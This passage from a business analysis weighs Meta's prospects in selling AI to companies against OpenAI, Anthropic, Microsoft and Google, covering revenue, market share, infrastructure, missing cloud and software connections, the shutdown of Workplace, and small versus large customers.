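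Friar also said that OpenAI's sales to companies had doubled in a quarter while consumer sales grew 20%. If each was $5 billion in the third quarter, company sales were $2.5 billion and consumer sales about $4.2 billion in the second. Total sales would then have grown 50%, so the figures are at least consistent with one another. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* also attributes the growth to newer models and products for companies.

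The gap between the two companies is less certain than the table makes it seem, because they may count sales through cloud partners differently. Annualized figures are even harder to compare. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in late September, while Friar's figure in November was about $50 billion. The higher figure seems to include the full value of sales by partners. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives only $40 billion, because sales were still rising during the quarter.

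Anthropic has also disclosed that most of its revenue comes from large customers. Sacra reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the 12 months to September. Together they accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. The rest came from some 40 million smaller customers, including individual subscribers, at roughly $230 each.

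Microsoft and Google are hard to compare with the others because they sell much of their AI inside larger contracts for office software and cloud computing. If the airline moves to a more expensive Office plan that includes Copilot, how much of the increase counts as AI revenue depends partly on accounting. Both companies also earn money when a customer buys Claude through their clouds. CIO Dive reports that companies spent $143 billion on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure covers far more than AI and includes other suppliers.

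Meta has published no comparable figure. Its apps earned $1.1 billion from sources other than ads. Even if all of that had come from companies, it would be less than a twelfth of Anthropic's implied figure.

### Market share and how settled the market is

Surveys disagree about who leads. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by the venture capital firm a16z, found that 78% of the large companies it surveyed used OpenAI. However, a16z has invested in OpenAI, and it surveyed only 100 executives. The 78% also measures how many companies use OpenAI, not its market share, so a company that spends $10,000 on OpenAI and $10 million on Anthropic counts once for each.

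Ramp, which issues company cards and tracks spending on them, found that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Ramp's data show actual payments, which are better evidence than executives' answers, but they cover only Ramp's own customers. Another article from that month, *Muse Spark Is Meta's Biggest AI Bet Yet* (Urwin, 2026), reports that businesses choose Claude about 73% of the time but doesn't explain what that figure counts.

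None of these figures is from the fall, and no neutral count from the fall appears to compare all five companies on the same basis. Revenue is probably the best guide for now, and by that measure Anthropic is well ahead of OpenAI among business customers.

The fall figures partly support Susan Li's view that nobody has the market "locked down." OpenAI doubled its sales to companies in three months, so customers must be able to change their spending quickly. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, notes that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Customers evidently adopt new models quickly, and some switch suppliers. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, shifted much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market.

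But most of those customers moved from one Anthropic model to another, which is easier than changing supplier. Sacra also gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900%, meaning existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as they had a year before. These customers had already completed a security review and agreed a contract with Anthropic, and a newcomer with a slightly better model would have to persuade them to do both again.

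### Advertising accounts and the chief information officer

Mark Zuckerberg and CJ Desai both count Meta's history with advertisers and other businesses among its main advantages. Desai called it a "proven track record" in a statement quoted in *Zuckerberg touts ‘significant’ AI opportunities as Meta launches enterprise platform* (Sunil, 2026).

The airline might well be one of those advertisers. If it spends $20 million a year on Instagram ads for summer fares, Meta is already in its purchasing system, with agreed payment terms. The head of marketing could then introduce Meta's salespeople to the chief information officer, who is in charge of the airline's technology.

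After that introduction, the advertising account helps very little. The airline's ad contract does not cover passengers' claims, so the security review starts from the beginning. The chief information officer will want to know how the model connects to a baggage system that may be 20 years old, which an expert in ad campaigns can't answer. If the project fails, the chief information officer gets the blame, not marketing. The account could even count against Meta, because the security staff may know Meta mainly as a company that uses personal data to sell ads.

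It is more useful when marketing or customer service has the budget. The airline's customer-service department might want Meta Business Agent to answer questions about baggage limits on WhatsApp, and could make the case for it themselves. They would still need the technology department to connect the agent to bookings.

Meta does not appear to have published how many of its advertisers have bought the Muse API or Muse Code. That number would be a much better test of Desai's claim than its total number of advertisers. Until Meta publishes it, the advertising relationship looks useful for getting a first meeting with a large company, but unlikely to do much to persuade that company to sign a contract.

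### Meta's other claimed advantages

Meta's infrastructure gives it an advantage over Anthropic, and probably over OpenAI. Meta owns far more of the equipment it needs than Anthropic does. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought about $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and it went from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million. It has since disclosed about $895 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing.

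Google and Microsoft also own enormous data centers, though, and Google designs its own AI chips. Meta also rents computing capacity. It signed a long-term agreement with the cloud company Nebius in March and expanded its deal with CoreWeave, another cloud company, in April, CIO Dive reports. Nick Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, told the publication that the industry is short of power and physical capacity more than model quality. If he is right, Meta could win customers by having capacity when rivals do not. But Meta is short of capacity too, because the Muse agent and the advertising business need the same machines.

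Low prices were Meta's clearest advantage in the summer, when buyers wanted to spend less on AI. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, which makes food-waste recyclers, called the risk of companies switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating." Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* warned buyers that suppliers had been subsidizing part of their AI use, and that these subsidies would not last once Anthropic had public shareholders.

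But prices have fallen since then. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and The Straits Times says "aggressive price cuts" helped OpenAI regain momentum. Meta's standard prices are now close to its rivals' for both its smallest and largest language models. The contributor tier is still far cheaper, but the airline could not use it for passengers' claims because Meta forbids personal information in that tier.

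Rogers' remark is also awkward for Meta, because the cheaper models he had in mind were open ones. To save money, a company can rent a Chinese open-weight model, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from an American hosting firm that retains none of the company's data. Meta's Muse Spark Open competes with these models, but customers who rented it this way would pay the hosting firm each month.

The fourth claimed advantage is the Muse agent's popularity. It passed 10 million accounts in six weeks, which is a fast start, but OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in November, and Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August. If a popular consumer product helps win business customers, both rivals have products with far more users.

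Popularity with consumers may also be of limited help in selling to companies. Urwin argued in April that Meta's focus on consumers would leave it behind rivals that depend on corporate revenue. Anthropic has far fewer consumer users than OpenAI but seems to earn more than twice as much from companies. ChatGPT's popularity surely helped OpenAI get into workplaces, but Anthropic still overtook it there. The Muse agent's success may help Meta mainly because employees will already know how to use it once there is a version their employers can approve.

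### The missing cloud and software connections

Meta has no general-purpose cloud where the airline could keep its booking system, databases and websites. Most of the data a model would need is therefore on servers run by another company, usually one that sells competing AI.

Ed Anderson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, drew the same distinction in August, when Zuckerberg was considering selling computing power. He told CIO Dive that Amazon, Microsoft and Google run full-service clouds, while Meta would probably offer only specialized infrastructure for training and running AI. He still saw an opening because about 80% of large companies use more than one cloud, often one major provider and several smaller ones, and demand for AI computing so far exceeds supply that almost anyone can enter the market. He expects much fiercer competition if supply ever catches up.

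Software connections are a more immediate problem. Copilot works inside the Office programs that hold a company's documents, and Claude can connect to both Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Meta's most extensive connections are in Meta Business Agent, whose larger version connects to hundreds of systems. WhatsApp Business' *Introducing Meta Business Agent AI* also promises larger companies "enterprise-grade controls," but these are for agents that talk to customers, starting in Meta's messaging apps. They don't meet the needs of the airline's accountants and engineers, and the Muse agent has no connectors that an employer can manage.

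CIO's *Meta wants to turn a billion customer chats into enterprise AI agents* (2026) reported in June that experts wanted Meta to prove it was different from the many strong companies already in the field, including Salesforce and Desai's former employer ServiceNow. One of the experts was the technology analyst Carmi Levy. Forgenex's summary of the article, *Meta bets on contextual AI*, says Levy found it out of character for Meta to pursue this kind of work but thought the company needed to be part of the shift to agents. Both points seem fair, but Meta's strategic reason for entering the market doesn't give a customer such as an airline a reason to buy from it.

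### A short record of selling to companies

Desai's unit is at least Meta's third recent attempt to sell AI to businesses. One was Clara Shih's Business AI group. VKTR's *How Meta's business AI group could compete in the enterprise market* noted that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were already well established. Another was an API for Meta's Llama models, previewed in 2025. The Information asked what had taken so long, since Meta's main rivals had offered APIs for years.

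The second was Enterprise Solutions, which Meta formed in the spring of 2026 under Naomi Gleit, its head of product. PYMNTS, citing The Information, describes teams that would work inside large customers: product managers to lead the relationship, data engineers to prepare the customer's data, and software engineers to connect Meta's products to existing systems. The airline would need similar help after signing a contract. Meta does not appear to have explained how Gleit's team fits with Desai's, or how many customers it has worked with.

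In the week that Meta launched Meta Business Agent worldwide, hackers persuaded a different Meta chatbot, which handles user support, to give them access to well-known Instagram accounts. Gleit told Reuters that the chatbot had only exposed a fault in a separate technical check. This may be accurate, but a corporate customer's security reviewers would still ask why Meta had connected the chatbot to a system with a faulty check.

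### The history of Workplace

Meta's longest experience of selling software to companies was Workplace, a private version of Facebook for employees. Meta, then called Facebook, launched it in 2016 after a trial period. Staff had a news feed, groups, chat and video, and their employer controlled the accounts. Workplace competed with the chat service Slack and later with Microsoft Teams.

In 2021, Facebook reported that Workplace had 7 million paying users. If each paid, say, $5 a month, they would have brought in $420 million a year. That would be a good-sized business for most software companies, but it is less than 0.2% of Meta's current revenue.

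Meta announced in May 2024 that it would close Workplace. Customers could use it normally until the end of August 2025, then only read and download their data until mid-2026. PYMNTS reports that Meta wanted to focus on AI, that worries about data security had hampered Workplace, and that the product had never connected well with the other tools companies used.

The Muse agent today has weaknesses worryingly similar to those two. The closure also gives the airline a practical reason for caution. Meta gave about two years' notice, which is reasonable, but every customer still had to move its staff and records to another product. Meta is so large that it can lose interest in a business other companies would be glad to have. A careful buyer would ask for a long notice period and an easy way to export its data.

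Workplace is much weaker evidence of whether companies will buy Meta's AI. An internal network is useful only if nearly everyone joins, so an employer had to move all its staff at once, often when it already had Teams as part of its Office contract. A team of five programmers can use the Muse API without anyone else in the company changing anything. The API is also much easier to replace, because it accepts rivals' request formats. Workplace was always a side business, whereas Meta needs the Muse models for its own apps. Meta would probably keep building them even if the unit's sales disappointed, but it might stop selling them.

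### Small businesses and large companies

A bakery in Mexico City has no chief information officer or security department. The owner can turn on Meta Business Agent in an app already on their phone, pay by card and turn it off next month. Gleit told Reuters that small businesses in particular ask for "one place that can do all the things," and many of them already use Meta to advertise and talk to customers. Meta's advertising relationship helps with these businesses because the person who buys the ads also chooses the software.

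UC Today's *Meta Launches AI Business Agent Inside WhatsApp to Take on Enterprise Rivals* says Meta's reach in messaging is the one thing Microsoft, Google and OpenAI can't copy, especially in countries where businesses already use its apps routinely. It also warns larger companies about relying on one channel that Meta owns, and recommends having a fallback.

Meta also faces competition for small businesses. Friar said that OpenAI's products for small and medium-sized businesses grew more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined. The bakery's owner may already use ChatGPT for recipes and letters to the landlord, and could also use it to write replies to customers.

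The other difficulty is that small businesses, though much easier for Meta to win, each pay little. At Anthropic's average of $230 a year for a smaller customer, Meta would need about 44 million of them to bring in $10 billion a year, more than a fifth of the 200 million businesses that use its apps. At the average for Anthropic's large customers, it would need about 4,600 customers.

A large company can use several suppliers, however. Sacra notes that many use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. The airline could use Copilot for office work, Claude for baggage claims and Meta Business Agent to answer passengers on WhatsApp. That would be a sale for Meta, but a much smaller one than supplying the model behind the airline's own systems.
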